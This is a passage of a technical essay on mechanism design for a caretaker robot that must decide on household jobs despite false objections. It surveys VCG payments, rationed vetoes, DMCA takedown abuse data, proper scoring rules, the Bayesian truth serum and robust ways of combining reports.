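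The bound also measures success by total reward, which a veto rule isn't designed to maximise. A designer who mainly wants to avoid seriously harming anyone may accept a large loss in total reward. Asking about one fixed proposal at a time is then reasonable, but the designer must choose each proposal without consulting the people who might lie about it.

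## Making false objections costly

The owner's son paid nothing for his false objection to the hedge. If objections had a price, he would have to decide whether getting his way was worth it. The right price makes honesty each person's best strategy, even when the robot chooses among several actions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because everyone prefers paying less to paying more, so some rankings can't occur. The usual way to set the price is the pivotal payment, which the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971.

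### The pivotal payment

Each person reports what an action is worth to them in money, compared with the default, and the robot acts if the total is above zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays what the change costs everyone else.

Suppose cutting the hedge is worth +6 to the owner, +5 to the son and −8 to the owner's sister.

| Sister's report | Total | Robot's decision | Sister pays | Her overall result |
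|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 (honest) | +3 | Cuts the hedge | 0 | −8 |
| −12 (false) | −1 | Leaves it alone | 11 | −11 |

The lie spares her a loss of 8 but makes the other two lose 11, which she has to pay, so she ends up 3 worse off. She would pay the same 11 if she claimed −1,000, because the payment depends only on what the others lose. Blocking the job benefits her only if she would lose more than 11 from the job, and in that case an honest report is enough to block it. Under a free veto, she could tell the same lie and pay nothing.

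A sister who really would lose 12 also pays 11, so sincere objections are expensive too. If she would lose only 8 and everyone is honest, the robot cuts the hedge and the supporters pay instead. The owner pays 3 and the son pays 2, because the robot would have left the hedge alone if either were absent. The sister gets no compensation for her loss. The robot can't give one person's payment to the others, because that would reward lying. If the owner received part of the sister's 11, he could increase his share by overstating what a cut hedge was worth to him.

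The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism applies the same idea to more than two options. The robot picks the action with the highest total value and charges each person for the loss that their report causes the others.

### What the payment takes for granted

The robot can add up these values only if everyone states them in the same unit. Possibilistic rules were meant to avoid the need for a common unit, since they use only the order of the numbers. When the values are added, changing the sister's 8 to 12 reverses the decision, even though 5, 6 and 12 are in the same order as 5, 6 and 8. A designer who chose a possibilistic rule because nobody could supply amounts would have to obtain them anyway.

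People must also be able to pay. If the sister has only 4 in the bank, she can't afford to block the job even if losing the hedge would make her miserable, while a rich neighbour could block it on a whim. Foreign courts paid Polish deputies to break up the Sejm, and would probably have paid much more.

People can avoid the payment entirely by colluding or using false identities. Suppose the sister also reports under an invented name, and each of her two identities claims −12. The total is −13, so the robot leaves the hedge alone. If either report were removed, the total would still be negative, at −1, so neither report alone changes the decision and neither identity pays. Two real people who agreed to exaggerate could do the same.

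Payments also can't make people honest under a rule that protects the worst-off person. Suppose the robot must do one of two jobs and picks the one with the higher minimum value, with values measured in money. The owner values cutting the hedge at 0.6 and painting the fence at 0.5. The sister could have either of two sets of values:

| | Hedge | Fence | Job the rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister strongly prefers the fence | 0.55 | 0.9 | Hedge |
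| Sister slightly prefers the fence | 0.4 | 0.5 | Fence |

The price can depend on which job the robot does, but not on which report led to it, because otherwise she would send whichever report was cheaper. If she strongly prefers the fence, she would gain 0.35 by pretending to have the second set of values, so the fence must cost her at least 0.35 more than the hedge. But if her preference is slight, she will report it honestly only if the fence costs at most 0.1 more, so no price meets both conditions.

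The economist Kevin Roberts proved a more general result in 1979. When there are at least three possible outcomes and no limits on people's values, payments can make honesty a dominant strategy only for rules that maximise a weighted total of those values, possibly with a fixed bonus for some outcomes. Using payments therefore usually means giving up the veto rule's aim. In the first example, the robot cuts the hedge even though the sister loses 8, which is the kind of outcome a veto is supposed to prevent.

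For a single proposal, a designer could keep the veto and sell it at a fixed price. At a price of 7, the sister would pay to save her hedge, and someone who would lose only 1 would stay quiet. But if two people object, the designer has to decide who pays. If both pay, each may stay quiet and hope the other objects. If neither pays, on the grounds that neither objection was decisive, an objector has a reason to recruit a second one.

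### Paying for honest feedback

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 2024 work by Sun and colleagues on fine-tuning a language model for several parties. Each party submits a reward model, a program that scores the language model's answers, and can gain by submitting one that exaggerates its preferences. Sun and colleagues prove that VCG-style payments make honesty a dominant strategy when training maximises the parties' total reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

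Most people can't write down a reward model or say how much money a trimmed hedge is worth to them. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) studies people who can only say which of two options they prefer. The system asks each person K such questions and uses the answers to estimate that person's costs. It then picks the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost and calculates VCG payments from the same estimates.

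They prove that, with high probability, nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying, whatever the others report. This amount shrinks roughly as 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. An honest participant can lose at most the same amount by taking part. If everyone is honest, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most about that amount per participant.

The number of questions needed depends on how many features determine a person's costs, not on how many allocations are possible. With ten features, the theorem applies only if the system asks each person more than 55 questions. A household might answer that many questions once, but not before every job in the garden.

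The proof assumes that each person's cost is a weighted sum of known features and that the designer knows how consistently people choose the option they prefer. The system infers the strength of a preference partly from the consistency of the answers, so if the second assumption is wrong, a naturally decisive person will seem to have more at stake than a hesitant one. Landolt and colleagues tested their method on a simulated electricity market, where a grid operator pays consumers to change when they use power, and not on a language model.

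Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical for training on human feedback, so their median-based method doesn't use them. They also describe a scheme by Hao and Duan that penalises labellers by reducing their influence instead of charging them money. The system tries to work out over time which labeller is most accurate, and adjusts everyone's weight accordingly. This assumes that labellers care about the reward estimate, when they may care about what the trained system does. It also requires some way to tell who is accurate, and nobody else can check the sister's report of how much she loves the hedge.

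### Rationing vetoes

Instead of charging people for objections, a robot can limit how many each person makes. Suppose it proposes ten jobs over a summer and lets each person veto two. Using a veto leaves one fewer for later, so someone who only slightly dislikes a job may let it pass. People only have to compare their own feelings about different jobs, not measure them against anyone else's, and a rich neighbour has no advantage. A limit therefore fits a possibilistic rule better than payments do.

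The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a related scheme, called storable votes, in 2005. Members of a committee receive a vote for each decision but can save votes for later, and the side that casts more votes wins. In a household of three, the sister could sit out two decisions and then cast three votes to save the hedge, outvoting the other two unless they had saved votes too. Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey tested the scheme in laboratory experiments in 2006. Participants didn't follow the theoretically optimal strategy, but they cast more votes on decisions they cared about more, and the group did almost as well as the theory predicted.

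Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that rationing can remove almost all the loss from strategic reports if the group links enough similar decisions. Suppose the owner wants every job done and the sister wants none. Each person's stake in each job is independently 1 or 3, with equal probability. Ideally, the person with the larger stake would win, with a coin toss to break ties. Counting only the winner's stake, this would give an average of 2.5 per job.

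If the robot asks about one job, both people claim a stake of 3, so a coin toss decides and the average is 2. Suppose instead that it asks about many jobs at once and lets each person claim a stake of 3 in exactly half of them. Claiming 3 raises a person's chance of winning a job from 1/4 to 3/4, so people do best by claiming 3 where their stake really is 3. Someone whose stakes don't match the quota has to misreport a few, but has no reason to misreport more.

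| Jobs linked | Average result per job | False claims per person, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no quota) | 2.00 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.41 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 4.0 |

The average approaches 2.5 as the number of jobs grows. This result requires the designer to know how often people have large stakes, since that determines the quota. Stakes must also be independent across people and jobs, and each person's satisfaction must add up across jobs. If the decisions come one after another, people must also care about later ones nearly as much as the present one.

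The caretaker's designer is unlikely to know those frequencies, because the case for a veto rule starts from the lack of trustworthy probabilities. The last column of the table shows a second problem. As the robot links more jobs, the share of false claims falls but their number rises, and on average half of them report a large stake as a small one. Over 100 jobs, each person does this about twice. This hardly matters if the large stake is strong feelings about a flower bed, but it matters a great deal if it is a disaster.

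A fixed number of vetoes has the same weakness, since the sister can't stop a third harmful job after using both of hers. Whoever proposes the jobs could exploit this. A gardening firm that wanted to remove the hedge could first suggest paving the lawn and felling the apple tree, so that she uses her vetoes on those. False identities are a problem here too, because each one brings more vetoes.

### Copyright takedown as blocking on assertion

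A third approach is to let anyone object for free and punish those who lie. American copyright law has done this on a huge scale since 1998, when Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The act added 17 U.S.C. 512, which protects online services from liability for their users' infringements. The Department of Justice (2017) told the Supreme Court that a service hosting users' material can keep this protection only if it removes allegedly infringing material when a copyright owner notifies it.

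The user can respond with a counter-notice. If the copyright owner doesn't then sue, the service can put the material back after 10 to 14 business days. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim that matters to the case is liable for the damage it causes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* also tells senders to state that the notice is accurate, but the penalty of perjury covers only the sender's claim to be the copyright owner or to act for the owner.

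*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), the most detailed study of the system, reports that the risks are very uneven.

| Choice | What the person or company risks |
|---|---|
| Sending a false notice | Proven damages, if a court finds that the sender knew it was false |
| Leaving material online after a notice | Up to $150,000 for each work infringed |
| Sending a counter-notice | A lawsuit, and giving the sender one's name and address |

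Removing material is therefore much safer for a service than leaving it up. One company told Urban and colleagues that rejecting a notice meant "betting the company". Four of the services they surveyed removed everything they received notices about. Like the caretaker robot, these services block things because of claims they often can't check.

### How many notices are questionable

Urban and colleagues took a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million that services had submitted to a public archive between May and October 2013. They and a team of law students compared each request with the material it targeted. In 4.2% of cases, the material clearly wasn't the work named in the request. One request on behalf of the television series *Girls*, for example, targeted an episode of *New Girl*. They also checked for problems such as inadequate identification of the work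 or possible fair use (lawful copying without permission), and found that 28.4% of requests were of questionable validity. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), the peer-reviewed version, gives 31%.

They also examined 1,732 requests about Google Image Search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, and 70.2% were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests. Without hers, 36.8% were questionable, so a single determined objector can evidently distort even a system with thousands of users.

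A questionable request isn't necessarily false or dishonest. Software sent most of the requests in the larger sample, and the confusion over *Girls* looks like a matching error. In 26% of cases, the reviewers could no longer examine the material, and they counted these requests as valid unless something else was wrong with them.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright* disputes the widely reported claim that almost 30% of all takedown requests are problematic, because the sample consists mainly of requests to Google. This is a fair objection to the headline, but Urban and colleagues state the limitation themselves. Google helped fund their study, though they say it had no influence on the methods or results. An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter found serious questions about the underlying copyright claim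 in 31% of 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, before automation became common, so automation can't be the only cause of problematic requests.

The volume of requests has grown since then. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion in 2025. Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million web addresses that copyright owners asked it to remove from Bing's search results in the first half of 2026. This figure excludes requests that failed a preliminary check, and it doesn't measure how many of the accepted objections were justified.

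YouTube's figures come closer to measuring dishonesty, because its staff classify some requests as likely false claims of ownership. In the first half of 2021, they judged 8.6% of requests through its public web form abusive and another 6.5% invalid, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. In 2025, the share of likely false ownership claims was still above 6%. These figures include only abuse that staff noticed.

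### Whether the penalties deter anyone

A penalty deters a liar only if the chance of paying it, multiplied by its size, exceeds what the lie is worth. If a false notice is worth $100 to its sender and one in a thousand leads to a penalty, the penalty must be more than $100,000. Under section 512, both the chance and the size appear to be small. Loren (2011) found that targets had brought few misrepresentation claims. Services told Urban and colleagues that lawsuits were slow and expensive, that it was hard to prove that a sender knew a notice was false, and that they were unlikely to recover much.

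Courts have made it harder still by asking what the sender believed, without requiring a full investigation. In the case that prompted the Justice Department's brief, Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music over a notice targeting a home video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. An appeals court ruled that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that a sincere belief that the use isn't fair is enough, even if mistaken. The court issued its final opinion in 2016, nine years after the video came down.

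Counter-notices add little deterrence because users almost never send them. Urban and colleagues surveyed services and copyright owners, and only one received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many users fear being sued, and one respondent described cases where allegedly abusive ex-husbands had filed notices to obtain their former wives' addresses from the counter-notices.

Nobody appears to have compared false notices with and without these penalties, but the high rates of questionable notices and the rarity of lawsuits suggest that the penalties have little effect. Urban and colleagues recommend extending the perjury statement to the claim of infringement itself, making reckless falsehoods punishable, and setting fixed damages that victims could recover without proving their losses. The Recording Industry Association of America argued that even reminding senders of their liability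 could discourage legitimate claims. Urban and colleagues doubt this because notices to Google Search from individuals rose more than sevenfold between 2009 and 2012.

Making claimants bear some of the cost seems to have a much greater effect. In 2025, 10,698 disputes in Content ID, YouTube's automated copyright system, reached the point where the claimant had to sue to keep the video offline. Claimants sued in fewer than 1% of them. The other claims may still have been valid, because suing over a minor video is rarely worthwhile even for someone who would win. A high cost deters honest objections as well as dishonest ones, just as the pivotal payment does.

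Restricting access may work better than threatening lawsuits. Google's *Transparency Report* attributes the abuse of YouTube's web form to the form being open to everyone. YouTube limits Content ID to companies that can show they need it, understand copyright and have the staff to run it. Just over 9,000 companies had access in 2021, and less than 1% of Content ID claims in the first half of that year were invalid or abusive. These companies could lose their access, but they are also more experienced than the average user of the web form, so the figures can't show how much of the difference in abuse is due to deterrence.

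The caretaker robot's designer would find it harder to punish false objections than a copyright court does. A court can find out who owns a song, but nobody can prove that the sister doesn't treasure the hedge. Some of the other lies are easier to expose. For example, the robot could ask the owner whether the gardening firm was writing for them, as it claimed.

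## Asking about preferences in ways that expose false reports

When the neighbour says that the household would miss the hedge, the robot may have no other evidence that this is true. There are methods for rewarding honest answers and looking for signs of false ones, the oldest of which was designed for forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast once the outcome is known

Suppose the robot asks the neighbour how likely the owner is to complain about a cut hedge, and charges him a penalty once it finds out. If he answers q, he pays (1 − q)² if the owner complains and q² if not. This is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If the neighbour really believes that the probability is p, his expected penalty is

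p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

His answer affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when he reports his real belief. If he believes 0.3, his expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest answer and 0.57 for an answer of 0.9. This scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest answer has the best expected score.

Answering 0.9 raises his average penalty by 0.36 units, so if saving the hedge is worth $50 to him, each unit must cost him more than about $139 to deter the lie. The calculation also assumes that he cares only about his average penalty. Someone who dislikes risk will move his answer towards 0.5, where the penalty is the same either way. *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman et al., 2009) presents a correction for this and tests it on forecasts of stock prices. The correction brought people's probabilities closer to adding up, but some discrepancy remained.

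The bigger obstacle is that the robot may never see an outcome. If a forecast of 0.9 stops it from cutting the hedge, nobody learns whether the owner would have complained, and the neighbour never pays a penalty for a false forecast. The robot could cut a few hedges at random despite the forecasts, but that would break the promise to respect the veto. It could instead score the neighbour against what the owner says on returning home, which works if the owner is honest. When the question is about a person's own tastes, the robot has nothing to check the answer against. Weaver and Prelec (2013) point out in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that anyone who already knew the right answers wouldn't need to run the survey.

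### When the honest answer is a range

The neighbour may also have no single probability to report. He may think only that the chance of an objection is at most 0.3, which possibility degrees can express. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) treats a possibility distribution as a set of probabilities, so a degree of 0.3 for the objecting model and 1 for the accepting one represents every probability of an objection from 0 to 0.3. The set is empty unless some model has degree 1, so no probability fits the combined reports when K is above 0.

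Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the theorem slightly and use it to argue that a philosopher can't both judge beliefs by their accuracy alone and represent them as sets of probabilities.

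Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a similar result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. They call a scoring rule proper if an honest report has at least as good an expected score as any other report, under every probability in the forecaster's set. They show that such a rule must give every forecast the same score.

Someone with no idea whether the owner would complain can't rule out any probability, including 0 and 1, so "no idea" must score at least as well as every other report whether or not the owner complains. For someone who thinks the chance is at most 0.3, reporting "at most 0.3" must score at least as well on average as "no idea" if the chance is exactly 0.3. Since "no idea" never scores worse in either outcome, the two reports must score the same in both. Possibility degrees can express both reports, so the obstacle applies to them too.

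Singh and colleagues encourage forecasters to report a range of probabilities honestly by telling them how the decision maker will use the range and paying them a share of the decision maker's utility. If the decision maker will act on the worst probability in the range, forecasters never lose by being honest, but they earn just as much by reporting only that probability. To make honesty strictly better, Singh and colleagues have the decision maker choose at random, after hearing the report, which weighted average of the range to act on.

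This would suit the caretaker badly, because it would have to replace its minimum with random averages and give out a share of a household utility it doesn't know. The report also affects the reward only through the action that follows, so distinguishing every probability would require a different best action for each, and the robot has only three actions.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep an ordinary proper scoring rule and ask which single forecasts a person would find acceptable under it. The answer depends on how the person makes decisions.

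| A forecast is acceptable if | What the acceptable forecasts reveal |
|---|---|
| It is best under at least one probability in the person's set | The exact set |
| No rival is better under every probability in the set | The set with any gaps filled in |
| Its worst expected score is as good as possible | One number |

With the Brier score, that one number is 0.5 if the person's range includes 0.5, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to 0.5. Someone who thinks the chance is between 0 and 0.3 and someone who thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3 both answer 0.3. The robot would therefore learn the least from people who reason as pessimistically as it does.

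None of this is close to being a product. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier* (2026) describes the closest work on scoring sets of probabilities as mainly theoretical and lacking a fully operational protocol.

### Comparing people's answers with each other

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, scores answers without needing an outcome to check them against. *Collective Revelation* gives the example of asking whether people prefer red or white wine. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual frequency and the geometric mean of the frequencies people predicted for it, so answers that are more common than people expected score highest.

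Suppose a manufacturer asks a large number of owners whether they would object if a robot cut their hedge without asking. Those who would object think that 40% of owners would, the others think that 20% would, and each group knows what the other thinks. An objector then expects 40% to object but expects the mean prediction to be only about 26%, because the others predict 20%. An objector who says "I would object" should therefore expect a score of ln(0.40/0.264), or 0.42. The table gives the other expected scores, taking each group's estimate as exact.

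| Owner's real view | Says "I would object" | Says "I wouldn't" |
|---|---|---|
| Would object | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| Wouldn't object | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Everyone does best by telling the truth, even objectors who know they are in the minority. This works because people treat their own view as evidence about what others think, and Weaver and Prelec say many experiments support this assumption. The proof also assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule, and that the sample is too large for one answer to matter. Weaver and Prelec doubted that real surveys meet these conditions, so they ran experiments.

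In the first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The truth serum group heard that the scoring rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would get $25. In the control group, a random third got the money. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. The truth serum group claimed fewer of the invented items than the control group and about as many of the real ones, even when they were paid to exaggerate. In another experiment, participants who were paid by the method without any explanation claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. The method also did better than asking people to sign an oath.

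These results are encouraging, but the temptation was small. Participants could earn $7.20 by claiming every item, against a chance at $25, and their answers didn't decide anything they cared about, whereas the neighbour does care about the hedge.

Collusion is a worse problem. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that honesty is only one of the possible equilibria. Suppose 100 owners have no objection to a cut hedge, and each predicts that 20% will object. If all are honest, each scores 0 in total, including the full method's separate score for accurate predictions. Now suppose 30 of them agree to say that they object and to predict that only 1% will. The geometric mean of the predictions falls to about 8%, so objections look surprisingly common and each of the 30 gains 1.30. They each lose 0.78 for their bad predictions, which leaves them with about 0.53, while the 70 honest owners lose 0.23 each.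 The truth serum has then rewarded false objections, and one owner with 30 false identities could get the same result.

A household also has too few members for the original proof to apply. Later versions cover small groups, but two people who collude in a family of four make up half the respondents.

### Choosing questions by regret

Adam and Destercke's system looks for contradictions in one person's answers and pays nobody. In their example, a user choosing a sandwich gives flavour a weight of w and price a weight of 1 − w, and each value of w is a preference model. A price grade of 10 means very cheap.

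| Sandwich | Flavour | Price | Value to her | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5 | 9 | 9 − 4w | 5 |
| Duck | 10 | 0 | 10w | 9 |
| Fish | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4w | 5 |
| Ham | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The system then works as follows:

1. It finds each sandwich's largest regret over all the models and recommends the sandwich with the smallest. At the start this is ham, which loses by at most 3, to duck, if she cares only about flavour.
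2. It asks her to compare the recommendation with the rival that could beat it by most, so the opening question is "ham or duck?"
3. It turns her answer into possibility degrees, using the certainty attached to it, and combines them with the earlier degrees by a t-norm such as the minimum or product.
4. It recalculates the regrets and repeats the process until the regret is small enough, K is too high or it reaches a limit on questions.

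Once the models have different degrees of possibility, the system finds the largest regret at each level and averages these values. If every answer is certain, the method reduces to ordinary minimax regret.

Suppose the user's real w is 0.9, so that duck is worth 9 to her, fish 7.6, ham 7 and cheese 5.4. She mistakenly picks fish over duck when asked to compare them. That answer fits only models with w up to 2/3, so if the system treats it as certain, it permanently discards her real preferences. It would next ask about cheese and ham, and she would choose ham. It would then stop with a calculated regret of 0, because ham is best under every remaining model, although the real regret is 2.

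If the answer has certainty 0.7 instead, models with w above 2/3 keep a degree of 0.3. When she later says, with certainty 0.9, that she prefers duck to ham, the models that rank ham higher fall to 0.1. Her real model is then among the most possible ones, and K is 0.7, so the system can detect that something is wrong.

Adam and Destercke tested this on 200 simulated users, each choosing among 30 options with four criteria. The users answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise. Since a random choice between two options is right half the time, about 15% of the answers were wrong. Each run ended after 15 questions, or earlier if the system found a contradiction or the regret reached 0.

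| Certainty given to every answer | Average real regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032 to 0.055 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030 to 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063 to 0.100 |
| 1 (ordinary minimax regret) | 0.105 | 0.082 to 0.127 |

Treating answers as fallible more than halved the regret at the two lower certainties, though the intervals for 0.9 and 1 overlap. Contradictions sometimes appeared as early as the third question. In simulations without mistakes, however, the estimated regret fell more slowly at lower certainties.

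*Handling Inconsistent Preferences using Possibilities and Information Fusion* (Adam and Destercke, 2023) compared several ways to repair contradictory answers. Ordinary minimax regret left users 0.125 short of their best option, and the possibilistic method left them 0.037 short. A naive correction of the answers increased the loss to 0.233. Keeping the best of the largest consistent sets of answers reduced it to 0.007, but a real system has to guess which set that is. The paper's heuristic for guessing gave a loss of 0.046, slightly worse than the possibilistic method without repair.

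They also tested users with more complex preferences than the system allowed for. The system found a contradiction in 8% of cases after 5 answers, 30% after 10 and 40% after 15, so it missed most of these mismatches when it had only 5 answers. They attribute the remaining cases to users whose preferences were simple after all.

### A careful liar causes no contradiction

None of these simulated users was trying to mislead. Suppose the caretaker uses the method on the owner's son, who likes a painted fence best, then a cut hedge, then an untouched garden. He answers as if he treasured the hedge by telling a single lie, that he would rather leave the garden untouched than cut the hedge. Each answer has certainty 0.7. The robot starts with every model on its original list at degree 1 and combines the answers by the minimum.

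| | ω₁ | ω₂ | ω₃ | ω₄ | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son answers honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Son lies about the hedge | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The alarm goes off when he is honest but not when he lies. No model on the list ranks the three actions as he really does, so his honest answers fit none of them, while his false ones fit ω₃ perfectly. Adding the missing model would stop the false alarm but wouldn't catch the lie.

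This happens because a model that fits an answer gets degree 1 from it, and the t-norm of any number of 1s is 1. So if all of a person's answers fit one model, K is 0, whether the model describes their real preferences or invented ones. Each consistent answer also narrows the possibilities, so the estimated regret keeps falling even when the preferences are invented.

Honest people, on the other hand, make mistakes. At the error rate in the simulations, a user has about a 91% chance of getting at least one of 15 answers wrong, though not every mistake leads to a contradiction. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in ten lies, and a check for contradictions flags 60% of honest users but only 20% of liars. Fewer than 4% of flagged users would then be liars, so a flagged user would be less likely than average to be lying.

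Researchers who study preference elicitation generally assume that inconsistent answers are mistakes rather than lies. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of error that cause inconsistency: noise in people's valuations, misperception of the outcomes and wrong answers. A common remedy is to tolerate contradictions up to a certain size, which also lets a liar's small contradictions go undetected.

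### Questions and evidence that a liar can't prepare for

Asking more questions helps catch people who improvise false answers. Someone who invents a love of the hedge may forget, twenty questions later, how much fence paint they said they would give up for it. The robot can ask about the same trade-off again in different words, or wait a few days between questions. But a liar who picks a value of w, or has software pick one, can calculate consistent answers to every question from it.

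The robot can also ask the sister to compare several pairs of actions, pick one pair at random, and do whichever action she chose from it. If her other answers have no effect, a false answer can only get her the action she likes less. This procedure is one of the lotteries that Gibbard's result allows. Its weakness is that the sister decides alone for one afternoon, even if others object.

Questions about invented items, like those in Weaver and Prelec's survey, could expose the neighbour. The robot might ask him whether the household likes a non-existent white rose by the shed. If he says yes, he is evidently willing to make claims about things he knows nothing about. Such questions can't distinguish deceit from carelessness, as Weaver and Prelec say of their own. They would also miss a neighbour who lies only about the hedge, because he would truthfully say that he has never seen the rose.

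Checking his record has a similar weakness. The robot could keep a Brier score for the claims it can later verify, such as when the owner will be back or which day the bins go out. That would show whether he is well informed, but it would not rule out a manipulator who answers accurately for months and then lies once.

Evidence from outside the conversation is more useful for exposing a false report, because the report may contradict it. Suppose the sister claims, with certainty 0.7, that she objects to cutting the hedge. Her claim alone leaves K at 0. The robot then finds that she booked a gardener to trim it in each of the last three years, and treats this as evidence, with certainty 0.6, that she doesn't mind. Combining the two by taking the minimum gives a possibility of 0.4 to the model in which she objects and 0.3 to the one in which she doesn't mind, so K rises to 0.6. Renormalisation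 would still favour the model in which she objects, because she claimed more certainty than the robot assigned to the evidence against it, but the robot now has a reason to ask her about the bookings.

Behaviour is most useful as evidence if the person gave something up for it and did it before they knew that the robot would look at it. Even then, it may not show what they want now, because people change their minds. A sister who came to love the hedge this spring, after a blackbird nested in it, has the same three bookings on record as a sister who is lying about loving it.

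## Combining reports so that no single source decides

A robot that can't tell the sister's false objection from a sincere one can still limit how much any single report counts. Suppose it asks five people how possible it is that the household would object to a cut hedge, and they answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. With θ at 0.5, if the robot goes by the highest answer, 1, one person vetoes the job. If it goes by the second-highest, 0.3, or the median, 0.2, it cuts the hedge.

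### Counting objections

More generally, the robot can use the m-th highest answer. This reaches θ exactly when at least m people answer θ or more, so the rule is a headcount, and nobody gains influence by answering 1 instead of 0.5. The maximum is the case m = 1, and the minimum is the case where m equals the number of sources. With five sources, the choice of m has these effects:

| m | Answers at or above θ needed to block | Answers below θ needed to clear |
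|---|---|---|
| 1 (maximum) | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 (median) | 3 | 3 |
| 5 (minimum) | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to 6, so making false objections harder makes it easier to suppress real ones. A manipulator also needs fewer false reports when honest people happen to agree with them. If two people sincerely object and m is 3, one false objection is enough.

As before, people do best by reporting their own wishes honestly when the robot chooses between one job and a fixed default, but not always when it has a third option.

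The robot has to count how many people might disapprove, even if their reasons differ. Suppose three people want to keep the hedge, one because a blackbird nests in it, one because it hides the road and one because a grandparent planted it. Each gives degree 1 to the model with their own reason and 0.1 to the other two. If the robot takes the second-highest degree for each model separately, all three models end up at 0.1, and it cuts a hedge that everyone wants to keep. It should first work out how possible each person considers disapproval, which is 1 for all three, and then take the second-highest of those degrees, which is also 1.

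It also has to leave out people with no opinion, such as the postman, because a headcount would treat them as objectors.

### Quotas for acceptable outcomes

In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis study a similar rule for lists of acceptable outcomes. Their quota operators keep every outcome that at least a given number of people accept, unless everyone accepts some of the outcomes, in which case the operators keep only those. For the three friends planning a holiday, a quota of 1 keeps four outcomes, a quota of 2 keeps three, and a quota of 3 keeps none. A caretaker robot with an empty list would fall back on its default.

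Quota operators are provably strategy-proof for the same three satisfaction indexes as the accept-or-reject distance. With a quota of 2, for example, Marie can't get rid of the long seaside trip by repeating her earlier lie that she rejects the long trip to both places, because Alain and Pierre both accept that trip to the seaside. As before, the result covers only people who don't care which acceptable outcome they get.

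Quota operators also never choose a compromise that nobody accepts, provided the quota is at least 1. Everaere and colleagues show why this matters with the example of several physicians who each write a prescription for the same patient, since mixing the prescriptions could be harmful.

A designer who doesn't know which quota to set can use the highest one that leaves at least one outcome, and the procedure is still strategy-proof. But this can leave several outcomes tied. A natural way to choose among them is to prefer those closest to what the remaining people want. Everaere and colleagues show that operators of this kind, which they call Gmin, are generally open to manipulation.

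### Discounting unreliable sources

A headcount treats all sources alike, but the robot may have good reason to trust the owner more than the neighbour. The usual way to express this in possibility theory is to give each source a reliability r between 0 and 1 and replace its degrees with

π′(ω) = max(π(ω), 1 − r).

A source with r = 1 keeps its degrees, and a source with r = 0 gives every model degree 1, which carries no information. In between, r caps the certainty of a claim, so with r = 0.5 the neighbour's claim counts as 0.5 certain whether the neighbour reports 0.6 or 0.99.

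Take the earlier dispute, in which the owner accepts a cut hedge with certainty 0.7 and the neighbour falsely objects with certainty 0.9.

| | Objecting model | Accepting model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's report | 0.3 | 1 |
| Neighbour's report | 1 | 0.1 |
| Neighbour's report with r = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minimum of the owner's and the discounted report | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The highest combined degree is 0.5, so the robot must renormalise. If it raises only the top degree to 1, the objection's degree stays at 0.3 and the robot cuts the hedge. If it divides every degree by 0.5, the objection's degree rises to 0.6 and blocks the job. Any r below 0.7 protects the owner under the first method, but the second requires an r below 0.4.

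Discounting also makes suppression harder. When the gardening firm claimed with certainty 0.8 that nobody would mind, it lowered ω₃ to 0.2. With reliability r = 0.5, it could lower ω₃ only to 0.5, which is still high enough for a veto. A source can clear an action on its own only if its reliability is above 1 − θ.

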